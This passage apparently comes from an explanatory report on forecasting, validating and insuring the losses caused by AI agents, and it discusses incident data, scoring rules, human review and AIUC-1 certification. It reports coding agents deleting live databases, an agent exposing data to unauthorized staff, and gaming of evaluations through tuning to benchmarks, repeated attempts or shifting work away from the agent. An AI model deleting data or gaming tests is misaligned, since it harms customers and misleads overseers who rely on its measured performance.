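Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because critics can find the particular estimate they disagree with and change it. Critics could not do this with a statement that the risk is "moderate". The baseline for small-business ransomware assumes that a ten-person group attempts 200 attacks a year with a 6.4% chance of success, which gives about 13 successful attacks. Historical sources suggested about 35, but the researchers put more weight on their own estimate of how many attacks ten people could manage. A critic who trusts the historical figure more can substitute it, which raises the baseline from $102 million to $280 million.

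SaferAI compares its work to WASH-1400, a 1975 study that was the first to systematically estimate the probability of nuclear reactor accidents. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident that year began with the kind of seemingly minor events that the study had found to account for much of the risk. This precedent supports publishing imperfect estimates, but it doesn't show that SaferAI's are close to the truth. The comparison is also limited because criminals, unlike a reactor's pumps and valves, change their behaviour when a crime becomes profitable.

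SaferAI has not yet validated the models against records of real incidents, but the report includes one rough check. In the baseline, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, which is fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. The comparison doesn't test the rest, which is the victims' cost of recovery, or how much AI adds to the damage.

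The invented company could check its fraud forecast more easily. It assumed 5,000 attempts and 100 successes a year, and its own records would show within a few months whether those numbers were roughly right, at least for the frauds it detected. It would need outside judgement mainly for what its records can't yet show, such as how many more fraudsters would try once they had access to better AI.

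## Checking forecasts against what incidents have cost

A company can check a forecast of common errors or frauds against its own records within months. A single company is unlikely to have enough serious losses to check a forecast of those, so it also needs other companies' records. Most public records of AI incidents leave out the cost, and they don't show how many incidents went unreported or how much the AI was used.

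### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public archive of reported harms, added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026. Its summary lists them by title and date. Incident 1471, for example, concerns an AI agent inside Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. To use this incident in a forecast, an insurer would need to know what the exposure cost Meta and how many similar requests the agent had handled safely. Many entries don't involve an agent's mistake. In the previous quarter's summary, the largest category was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media.

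Publicity also affects which incidents get into the records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that highly visible or socially alarming harms are more likely to surface than slower ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Business losses probably follow a similar pattern, since a wiped database is more newsworthy than 4,000 errors costing $40 each. Publicized incidents would then cost much more on average than errors in general, but their combined cost would be less than the total loss.

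Turning incident counts into rates requires a measure of use, which can be hard to find. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) studied 296 deepfake incidents and found that no regulator counts them per unit of use. It estimated use from the GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, given to eight software projects. Stars show how many developers were interested in the software, which is only loosely related to how many deepfakes people made with it.

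### Lawsuits and claims measure different things

Court records at least show that someone thought the harm was worth suing over. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Filings grew by 59% from 2023 to 2024 and by 137% from 2024 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Personal injury claims, which here concern privacy violations and misuse of personal data, made up 10.2%. These figures don't measure how much money was lost. A court may dismiss a suit, or the parties may settle for an undisclosed sum.

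Lawsuits and incident reports also cover different harms. According to *Visible to the Court* (2026), intellectual property accounts for 28.79% of US federal court opinions about AI, but the closest category in the incident data contains only 0.20% of incidents. System failures and limitations, the category most relevant to a company forecasting an agent's mistakes, account for 26.42% of incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions. An insurer that relied on court records would therefore learn very little about failures such as an agent deleting customer records.

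A larger dataset, which combines 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, has the same gap. Companies that deploy AI "barely register" in it, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). This may change, because an analysis by the consulting firm J.S. Held found litigation shifting from how developers build AI systems to how those systems act after deployment (Carolino, 2026, *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*).

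Insurers' files contain the costs that public records lack, but the files are private, and Allianz has acknowledged that most insurers can't identify the AI losses in them. Allianz warned in November 2026 that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." Hinton reports that the losses are hard to find partly because employees often use AI tools without approval or documentation. Allianz has some AI claims worth millions of euros. Its press release, published as LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), gives examples such as accidents blamed on faulty vehicle safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. The release puts possible industry losses from "these cases" at around $100 million, which could be a total, although Hinton interprets it as the cost of each case.

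Allianz divides AI losses into four types, and an agent evaluation would forecast mainly the first:

- In a direct loss, the AI causes harm through a wrong action or output.
- In an AI-related loss, the harm comes from a wider business or legal problem, such as executives exaggerating what their AI can do.
- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to commit fraud or attack computers.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the consequences worse.

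Hinton describes a retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. When the platform running the AI went down, the retailer's distribution centres switched to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. The AI hadn't made a mistake, so testing its error rate wouldn't have predicted the disruption. Similarly, US investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, but these suits mostly concern what executives disclosed. An insurer that combined all four types in one total couldn't use it to check a forecast of agents' errors.

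Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database with standard categories, and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths. Insurers may be reluctant to give competitors data they paid for through claims, but Trout and colleagues argue that any advantage from private AI data will erode quickly, so insurers would lose less by sharing than they might think.

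### What the published costs include

The few published costs range from hundreds of dollars to more than a billion, and they measure very different things.

| Incident | Published cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | C$812 | Damages, interest and fees awarded to one customer |
| Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases invented by a chatbot | $5,000 | A court sanction |
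| Deloitte Australia delivered a government report with AI-generated errors | Part of a A$440,000 fee | A refund to the client |
| A Replit coding agent deleted a live database | None | |
| A coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database | None | |
| A deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong | About $25 million | Money sent to the fraudsters |
| A Tesla crashed while using Autopilot | Over $240 million | Damages awarded by a jury |
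| Anthropic used pirated books | $1.5 billion | A settlement with authors |

The two incidents most like agent A's serious errors have no published cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites both as evidence that agents can cause irreversible losses and notes that the PocketOS deletion reportedly took nine seconds, but it gives no dollar amount for either.

The existing figures are incomplete. The Air Canada award leaves out the airline's legal costs and any losses from other customers who received the same advice. Deloitte's refund leaves out the cost of correcting the report and any business it lost afterwards. The Deloitte and *Avianca* cases also involved people using AI to write documents, not agents acting on their own.

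The largest figure is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which S&P Global says concerned about half a million pirated books used to train its chatbot, or roughly $3,000 a book. No agent test would have forecast this loss, because it depended on how Anthropic had obtained its training data rather than on how the model behaved. An insurer covering Anthropic would have needed to examine its data purchases, but an insurer covering a company that only uses Anthropic's models would distort its loss history by including the settlement.

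### What 10,037 cyber incidents can validate

Besides its expert audit, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* used two substitutes for insurance claims. The first was the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of cybersecurity incidents. Software matched 10,036 of 10,037 incidents to at least one kind of loss used by the pricing method, such as data exposure, disruption or fraud.

This shows that the method's list of losses has few obvious gaps, at least for cyber incidents. It doesn't show how often agents cause those losses, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. Data exposure appeared in 93.1% of the incidents, but the incidents came from a database of security breaches. A support agent may be much more likely to issue a wrong refund than to leak data. The categories are also so broad that a high match rate is easy to get, and one of them, for physical and environmental incidents,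 is there for cases the method doesn't cover.

The second substitute was a set of 31 public events, 28 of which had a dollar amount. The paper used these "anchors" to check that its assumed losses were on a plausible scale. The amounts range from the Air Canada award, which the paper lists as $812 without mentioning that it was in Canadian dollars, to $2.3 billion for a 2024 cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. The largest amount is almost 3 million times the smallest, so an assumption that agent A's serious errors cost either $5,000 or $5 million each would pass this check.

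Most of the incidents used as anchors aren't AI failures. The largest for customer support, at $292 million, is the 2013 theft of payment card data from the retailer Target. The largest for coding is Delta Air Lines' disputed estimate of its losses from a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike. These cases help in choosing a worst case because they show how much damage a computer system failure can cause. Validating a price would require data on a set of insured agents, including the many that never caused a claim, with the forecast for each and the amount the insurer eventually paid.

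### Writing the forecast down first

The invented company can start collecting such evidence itself. Before the year begins, it should record the forecast, the version of the agent, the expected number of tasks and the safeguards in place. It should also define a serious error and decide how staff will look for them, what costs to include and how long to wait for late claims. Otherwise, someone could reclassify serious errors as minor after a bad year and conclude that the forecast was right.

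The company should record its safeguards because it may change them in response to the forecast. Suppose it expects 200 serious errors and starts requiring a person to approve every deletion. If only 20 serious errors then get through, the forecast may still have been accurate for the system the company tested. To find out, the company should count the deletions that reviewers stopped as well as those that went ahead.

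A company checking a forecast also needs to set a date for the final count. If a customer discovers a deleted record in March and sues in June, a total calculated in January will be too low. Insurers handle this by estimating how much more they will pay on claims that are still open or not yet filed. A company can more simply score the forecast twice, at the end of the year and again a year later.

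### Scoring a range of possible losses

Forecast ranges are well calibrated if they contain the actual loss as often as the forecaster claims. Out of twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain the loss. Twenty forecasts give only a rough check, though. Ranges that are too narrow, and contain the loss only 80% of the time, would still contain it eighteen or more times in about one in five sets of twenty forecasts. Twelve monthly forecasts based on the same test are even weaker evidence, because an error in that test would affect all of them.

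A forecaster can also get good coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) prevents this by judging the whole distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the actual loss, then:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The CRPS is in dollars, and lower is better. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the result. The second lowers the score of a more uncertain forecast, but spreading the forecast out also increases the first term, so a wider forecast scores better only if the uncertainty is justified. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

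Suppose two forecasters both expect agent A to make 200 serious errors at $5,000 each. The first treats 200 as the known average, which gives a 95% range of 172 to 228 errors. The second takes into account that the test found only three errors, which widens the range to about 41 to 482. The table shows their approximate scores for two possible outcomes.

| | 90 errors happen | 200 errors happen |
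|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | $510,000 | $17,000 |
| Wide forecast | $280,000 | $136,000 |

The narrow forecast does better if its rate is right and much worse if it isn't. An overconfident forecaster can get lucky and score well in a single year. But CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best average result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Over many years or many companies, overconfidence should hurt a forecaster's score more than it helps.

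CRPS is much less useful for checking rare catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a $1 million catastrophe is 2% a year. In a year without one, a forecaster who reports 2% scores $400, while a forecaster who says it can't happen gets a perfect score of zero. If the catastrophe happens, the first scores $960,400 and the second scores $1 million. On average, the accurate forecaster does better by $400 a year, which is so small compared with the swings caused by ordinary errors that one company would need decades to see the difference. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect 20 catastrophes a year and could check the 2% much sooner, as long as the catastrophes didn't all come from one shared fault.

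Some decisions depend only on whether the forecasts put agents in the right order. An insurer could sort its customers into five groups by forecast loss and check whether the average actual loss rises from each group to the next. If the forecasts were worthless, the groups would come out in the right order only one time in 120. Forecasts can pass this test even if every one is twice as high as it should be. But they can fail it if some customers record errors more thoroughly than others, because the company with the most thorough records may appear to have the worst agent.

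A company that chooses agent A over agent B also does not learn what losses B would have caused. It could find out by randomly assigning some of the work to each agent, but it would then incur more losses from whichever agent is worse.

### When 90 errors are recorded instead of 200

Suppose the company uses agent A for a year and records 90 serious errors in 200,000 tasks. Combining these with the three errors in 3,000 test tasks gives a new forecast for the same amount of work:

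(3 + 90) ÷ (3,000 + 200,000) × 200,000 ≈ 92 errors

At $5,000 each, 92 errors would cost about $460,000, less than half the original $1 million. The forecast also looks much more precise, with a 95% range of 74 to 112 errors.

But suppose half of the serious errors went unnoticed. The agent would then have made 180, which would cost $900,000 if all of them were eventually discovered. The original forecast of 200 was close, and the update made it less accurate. The true number is far outside the new range because the range accounts for chance but not for missing records. Another year of equally incomplete records would narrow the range without moving it closer to 180.

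Three errors in the original test's 3,000 tasks are about twice as likely if the true number is 180 a year as if it is 90. That isn't enough to settle the question, so the company would have to look for unrecorded errors. Suppose serious errors can happen only in the 4,000 tasks a year in which the agent edits a record. If the company thoroughly rechecks 2,000 of these at random and finds 90 serious errors, of which staff had already recorded 45, it can infer that its records contain about half of all serious errors. Dividing the year's 90 recorded errors by one half gives an estimate of 180. If the reviewers also miss some errors, this estimate will be too low.

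Each count may also suit a different purpose. The company hasn't yet paid for repairs or compensation for errors that nobody has noticed, so 90 may be the better basis for this year's spending. But customers may already have lost orders because of the other 90 errors, and some may claim compensation later.

### How much weight experience deserves

Insurers combine a customer's own record with other evidence by credibility weighting:

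new estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z is between 0 and 1 and grows with experience. A common formula is Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of tasks the customer has completed and k is the number at which the customer's own record gets half the weight. Pooling agent A's test with its first year is the same as setting k to 3,000, the number of tasks in the test. Z is then 98.5%, and 0.985 × 90 + 0.015 × 200 again gives about 92. With that k, real work would get more than half the weight after one week.

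An insurer with many customers can choose k by comparing them. k should be small if customers' true error rates differ widely, because the average then predicts any one customer's rate poorly, and larger if the rates are similar and most of the variation is due to chance. Suppose comparable companies average 150 serious errors per 200,000 tasks, and the insurer sets k at 50,000. Then Z is 0.8, and the forecast for agent A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 150, or 102 errors.

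One company's experience should have very little weight in a forecast of catastrophes. Suppose a company estimates that its agents will wipe one database in 10 million tasks, and gives this estimate the same weight as a record of 10 million tasks with one such event. After a year of 200,000 tasks without a wiped database, the estimated rate falls to one in 10.2 million, and the forecast falls by only 2%. If an agent does wipe a database that year, the forecast nearly doubles. A year without a catastrophe is therefore a poor reason to cancel insurance against one.

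All of these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Suppose the developer releases a new model, and that about a third of such updates either more than double the serious error rate or cut it by more than half. The 90 errors recorded with the old model would then provide only about as much evidence as two or three observed with the new one. If the new model made six serious errors in a 3,000-task test, giving the old record full weight would lead to a forecast of about 95 errors a year and obscure the sign that the error rate had risen. Discounting the old record properly would raise the forecast to about 200.

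Experience with earlier models still has some value. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall as replay. A company can estimate how quickly its own records go out of date by checking how much error rates changed after earlier updates.

The cost per error also needs updating. If a court decision raises compensation, last year's error count may still be a good guide to how often errors happen, but last year's average cost is too low.

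### Car crash tests and real injuries

Car safety offers a precedent for checking test results against real harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crashes new cars under controlled conditions and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Teoh and Lund compared the ratings with records of real crashes. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, the driver's risk of death was 70% lower in cars rated good than in cars rated poor, 64% lower in those rated acceptable and 49% lower in those rated marginal, so the risk fell with each better rating. For frontal crashes, IIHS reports a 46% lower risk of death in cars rated good than in those rated poor.

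*Relationship of Dynamic Seat Ratings to Real-World Neck Injury Rates* (Farmer et al., 2008) also compared ratings with insurance claims, in this case from rear-end crashes. Drivers in seats rated good had 15% fewer neck injuries than drivers in seats rated poor, and 35% fewer neck injuries that lasted at least three months. A test can therefore predict severe outcomes better than ordinary ones, which is encouraging for forecasters who care most about expensive failures.

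These ratings measure what happens to people in a crash, not how often a car crashes, so they correspond to the severity part of an agent forecast. They also rank cars rather than predict a dollar amount. An agent evaluation could pass the same kind of check if failures by high-scoring agents cost less, even if it couldn't forecast any company's total loss.

Researchers could do these studies partly because a car keeps the same design for years, so thousands of crashes can accumulate for one rating, and because fatal crashes are hard to hide. Agents change more often, and their failures are easier to overlook. Even car ratings become less informative over time. After nearly every new model had earned a good rating in the side test, IIHS introduced a harder version in 2021 with a heavier and faster barrier. A benchmark that every agent passes would likewise fail to distinguish risks that cause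 small losses from those that cause large ones.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up a similar research body for AI. It could test agents in the same way for every insurer and compare the scores with the insurers' pooled claims. It would have to work much faster than researchers did for cars, or the agents would be obsolete before the results arrived.

### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo's driverless cars are a closer comparison, because software makes the decisions and the evidence comes from liability claims. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with a human-driver baseline built from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles.

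| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims | 26 | 2 | 92% |

The second reduction, in bodily injury claims, is less certain because it rests on only two claims. If we account only for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Both claims were still open at the time of the study, so Waymo might not have had to pay either. The study also counted claims without comparing their total cost, and Waymo had an obvious interest in the result. Still, Swiss Re's baseline came from ordinary insurance records, and both reductions are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

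The study supports Waymo's claim that its cars cause fewer insured losses than human drivers do. But it doesn't validate a test score, because the researchers didn't compare a forecast made before the cars were on the road with the number of claims that followed. For that comparison, Waymo would have needed to publish a predicted number of claims for a particular version of its software, along with the expected mileage and locations.

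Insurers would also struggle to make the same comparison for office work. They know roughly how many claims human drivers cause per million miles, but few companies count how often their support staff delete a record or refund the wrong customer. A company about to replace some of its staff with an agent could collect this baseline first. It could then tell whether 90 serious errors a year was worse than before, even without a forecast.

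### Whether agent tests predict claims

No published study has yet compared an agent evaluation's loss forecasts with the insurance claims that followed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* acknowledges that histories of closed claims for AI agents don't exist yet. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that insurers need a test result that predicts how often losses happen, a way to convert it into expected costs, and a way to combine those costs across many customers. He has seen no public demonstration of this.

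In the closest published work, Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates found after release, but they didn't measure what the misbehaviour cost.

Insurers may have private evidence. Proeve reports that Armilla, which sells AI insurance, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks before certifying them. Proeve points out that such evidence isn't independent when the evaluator sells the insurance. An insurer has good reason to want accurate prices, but it may also want customers to believe that its certificate predicts fewer losses.

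Even an insurer with 500 customers might not have enough claims to test its evaluations. Suppose 4% of them make a claim in a year, or 20 in total, and customers whose agents scored in the worse half are twice as likely to claim as the others. The insurer would expect about 13 claims from the worse-scoring half and 7 from the better half. To meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, it would need a split of at least 15 to 5, which would happen only about 30% of the time. With 100 claims, it would detect the difference about 90% of the time. Collecting that many would take one year with 2,500 customers or five years with 500, and by then most of the 500 would probably have replaced the agents that the insurer tested.

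## Using a loss forecast to decide, price and insure

A company can use a loss forecast before insurers have collected claims data. Some decisions, such as which tasks a person should check, would be the same across a wide range of possible losses.

### When a human review pays for itself

Suppose the invented company can pay someone $3 to check one of agent A's tasks before the result takes effect, and reviewers catch 80% of serious errors. Each error they catch saves $5,000, so reviewing a task is worthwhile if:

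probability of a serious error × 0.8 × $5,000 > $3

The threshold is a probability of 0.075%, or one serious error in 1,333 tasks. A makes one in 1,000 on average, so reviewing everything would pay. But suppose the company can pick out the riskiest 18.4% of tasks, such as those in which the agent deletes a record or issues a large refund. These have a serious error rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.01% for the rest. The yearly results are approximately:

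| Tasks reviewed | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| The riskiest 36,800 | $110,000 | $736,000 | $625,000 |
| The other 163,200 | $490,000 | $65,000 | −$425,000 |

Reviewing only the riskiest tasks saves three times as much as reviewing everything, and it leaves more room for mistakes in the forecast. Reviewing everything loses money if reviewers catch less than 60% of serious errors, which is a real possibility when only one task in 1,000 contains one. Reviewing only the riskiest tasks saves money as long as reviewers catch more than 12%. If A's true rate of serious errors were at the bottom of its confidence interval, about 41 a year, reviewing everything would lose about $436,000, while reviewing only the riskiest tasks would still save about $40,000.

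The least certain number is the 0.01% serious error rate for the tasks that nobody reviews. If all three serious errors in A's test came from the riskiest 18.4% of tasks, the other 2,448 tasks had none. By the rule of three, their serious error rate could still be as high as one in 816, which is above the threshold for review. The company could check by reviewing 5,000 of these tasks at random, for $15,000. If reviewers found no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold, even allowing for the 20% of errors that reviewers miss. If the true rate is one in 10,000, reviewers would find no serious errors about two-thirds of the time.

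Review narrows the gap between the two agents but doesn't close it. With the targeted review, A's errors and reviewers together cost about $534,000 a year, compared with B's $320,000.

### Fewer reviews for the same tail loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* generalizes this threshold by proving that the cheapest policy is to intervene whenever doing so reduces the expected claim by at least the intervention's extra cost. Stopping every use of a dangerous tool is therefore best only if the tool's name is enough to determine both amounts. It usually isn't, because the same command can delete a temporary file or a customer's records.

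The paper compared several policies on 1,000 of the SWE-smith coding traces. "Trace control" applies the threshold to each trace, and the AI panel is a set of recorded recommendations about which traces to review. The first row is calculated from the 72% reduction the paper reports for trace control.

| Policy | Share reviewed | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Stop all dangerous tools | 25.7% | $5,018 |
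| Trace control | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| AI panel | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

Trace control matched the panel's tail loss with little more than a third of the reviews. But the comparison favors trace control because the same rules choose which traces it reviews and set the losses used to score every policy. The panel made its recommendations without setting any dollar values. The rules also assume how much of a claim each review prevents. The experiment shows that a company would need fewer reviews if it knew where its losses were, but not that the trace score can find them.

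The paper also examines whether review makes more work insurable. It counts a task as viable if its value to the customer covers the expected claim, a charge for bad outcomes, and the costs of review and administration. When the charge for bad outcomes was high (a tail loading of 1.0), review raised the viable share of simulated tasks from 51.5% to 67.5%. On the coding traces, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%. With no charge for bad outcomes, review lowered the viable share of simulated tasks from 100% to 91.6%. That could not happen if customers could skip reviews that cost more than they save, so the policy the paper labels "best" must sometimes require such reviews.

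### Why a price alone prevents no loss

In the same experiment, accurate pricing did not change the tail loss. If the invented company pays an $800,000 premium for agent A, the agent still makes 200 serious errors, and the premium only changes who pays for them. A price prevents losses if it leads someone to act differently, for example by switching to agent B, adding a safeguard or giving the agent less work.

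Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. In the case of the deleted customer record, for example, each party would gain a different amount from avoiding the error, so each would want reviews at a different error rate.

| Whose loss counts | Loss per error | Review pays above one error in |
|---|---|---|
| Company with insurance | $2,000 | 533 tasks |
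| Insurer | $3,000 | 800 tasks |
| Company without insurance | $5,000 | 1,333 tasks |
| Everyone together | $10,500 | 2,800 tasks |

For a group of tasks with one serious error per 1,000, review would save an uninsured company more than it costs. Once the company buys insurance, review would cost more than it saves either the company or the insurer alone, but it would still be worthwhile if they shared the cost. The riskiest 18.4% of tasks are well above every threshold at which review becomes worthwhile. Reviewing those tasks would cost $110,000 and save the insurer about $442,000 in claims, so the insurer could profitably pay for all the reviews. It could also make review a condition of cover.

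*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends that customers bear part of the loss, partly because insured customers may move their agents into higher-stakes work. It also recommends that developers keep some liability, since full coverage would reduce their incentive to invest in safety.

Better forecasts can also help an insurer keep its low-risk customers, because it can charge them less than high-risk ones. Suppose half of its customers have an expected claim of $1,000 and half $9,000, and it charges everyone $5,000. The safer customers may leave, after which the insurer has to charge $9,000 to break even. In the paper's simulated market, a single price per product drove out low-risk customers in this way, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring financial work.

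### How agent tests enter insurance

The clearest current link between tests and cover is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million of funding and a plan to offer standards, audits and liability cover together. The standard has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that it is the only one that requires agents to reach set scores in standardized performance tests. (Three of them, including Trout, work for AIUC, which they disclose.)

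For certification, outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC explained this process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives a hypothetical example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorized refund. The auditor would look for evidence of approved tools, transaction limits and records of each tool call. Testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorized actions or reach restricted data. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

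The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to put an AIUC-1-backed policy into effect. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and unnamed "leading insurers" provide the cover. The announcement gives no failure rates, premium or policy limit. Even if an agent passed every test in a category with the average number of tests, about 417, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as one in 139. The tests are also designed to cause failures, so an insurer can't use the failure rate directly as the frequency of failures in ordinary use.

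A narrower kind of cover works like a warranty. Munich Re and the AI insurer Armilla have both sold cover that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. The test result then helps set the price and also determines whether the insurer pays, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. If a policy paid whenever an agent's error rate exceeded 3%, agent B would trigger it at 4%, while agent A, at 2.1%, could make 200 serious errors a year without a payout. Trout and colleagues expect such guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

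### What a good result does to the premium

Companies considering certification would want to know how much it would save them. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares certified agents to cars with airbags. He predicted to Goldman that they could get better insurance terms, but didn't specify a discount. The discounts that Trout and colleagues cite come from nuclear and cyber insurance.

In the running example, if certification led the company to fix faults that caused a quarter of A's serious errors, the insurer's expected payment would fall from about $606,000 to $456,000. With the other terms of the premium unchanged, the price would drop from $800,000 to about $600,000. That saving alone would justify spending up to $200,000 a year on certification. But if certified agents turned out to cause as many losses as others, the insurer would collect $200,000 less in premium with no reduction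 in its expected payment.

Trout and colleagues suggest giving agents a graded score instead of relying on a pass-or-fail result. They base this on a US schedule that scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to put out fires. Property insurers use those scores to set premiums. A similar score for agents could combine stress-test results with the quality of safeguards, monitoring and governance. The score would still need adjusting for each use, because two agents with the same model and certificate can carry very different risks.

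### Who pays the tester

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each step. Zeltser also compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

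Kvist draws a comparison with car safety, where independent bodies rather than carmakers run the crash tests. The comparison supports taking tests away from developers. But unlike an insurer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety doesn't sell policies, so it would gain no premiums from overly generous ratings.

Clients also choose their auditor. The audit firms Schellman and BSI both offer the controls audit for AIUC-1, so a client could favor whichever asks fewer questions. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used security report. AIUC limits this problem by running the technical tests itself. The client's control over scope is harder to fix, because AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent and the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The invented company could certify a version of A that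 can't edit records, then give the working version that permission. The certificate might still satisfy customers who don't ask what it covers. Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes its own standard, lists pressure from customers and procurement teams among the reasons to seek AIUC-1.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest, acknowledges that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and warns that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If insurers all used a test that missed the same failure, they would all undercharge for it, which would be a new source of correlated loss.

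Similar conflicts arise when governments rely on private testers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses proposals to license private organizations to certify AI developers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such organizations, and a bill in the US House would require the largest developers to hire one. Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organization that judges them. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake.

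### Gaming a loss test

Developers can also train an agent to do well on the test without making it much safer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, their customers, funders and a regulator. The simulated developers learned from their scores what each benchmark rewarded and invested in that, even where customers needed something else. Keeping the test questions and scoring weights private reduced the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation measured satisfaction, not financial loss, and the researchers offer it as a source of hypotheses. Its results suggest that keeping a test private won't correct it if it gives the wrong weight to different failures.

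Repeating a test is a simpler way to get a misleading pass. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and allows no serious errors. Agent A would pass 61% of the time on one attempt, but the same agent would pass at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. Insurers should therefore ask for every result, including those from versions the vendor withdrew.

An agent can also lower its measured losses by doing less. If A passed the riskiest 18.4% of tasks to staff, its serious errors would fall from 200 a year to about 16. At $10 per task, the staff would cost $368,000. That might be sensible, but a test that counted only the agent's errors would show a 92% improvement and omit the staff cost.

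The company could reduce its forecast even more cheaply by changing its contract. Suppose its new terms give customers no compensation for deleted records. The company's loss per serious error falls from $5,000 to the $1,500 cost of rebuilding the record, so its forecast for these errors drops from $1 million to $300,000. The insurer's forecast drops from $600,000 to zero, because $1,500 is below the deductible. The customer now loses $9,000 per error instead of $5,500, and the combined loss is still $10,500. A forecast that reports everyone's loss alongside the company's would show that the loss had shifted to customers.

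Insurers may also suppress evidence of risk. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in cyber insurance where lawyers supplied by insurers stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This can reduce the insurer's payout but make another attack more likely to succeed. Trout proposes disclosure rules and clearer liability laws.

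### When an insurer pays for its own mistakes

The standard reply to these objections is that an insurer loses money if it trusts a bad test. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that their company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Insurers may also have stronger reasons than their customers to prevent some losses. Trout compares them to an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and benefits when one fireproof house protects the houses around it. Similarly, an insurer with hundreds of customers using the same model would gain more from finding a fault in it than any single customer would.

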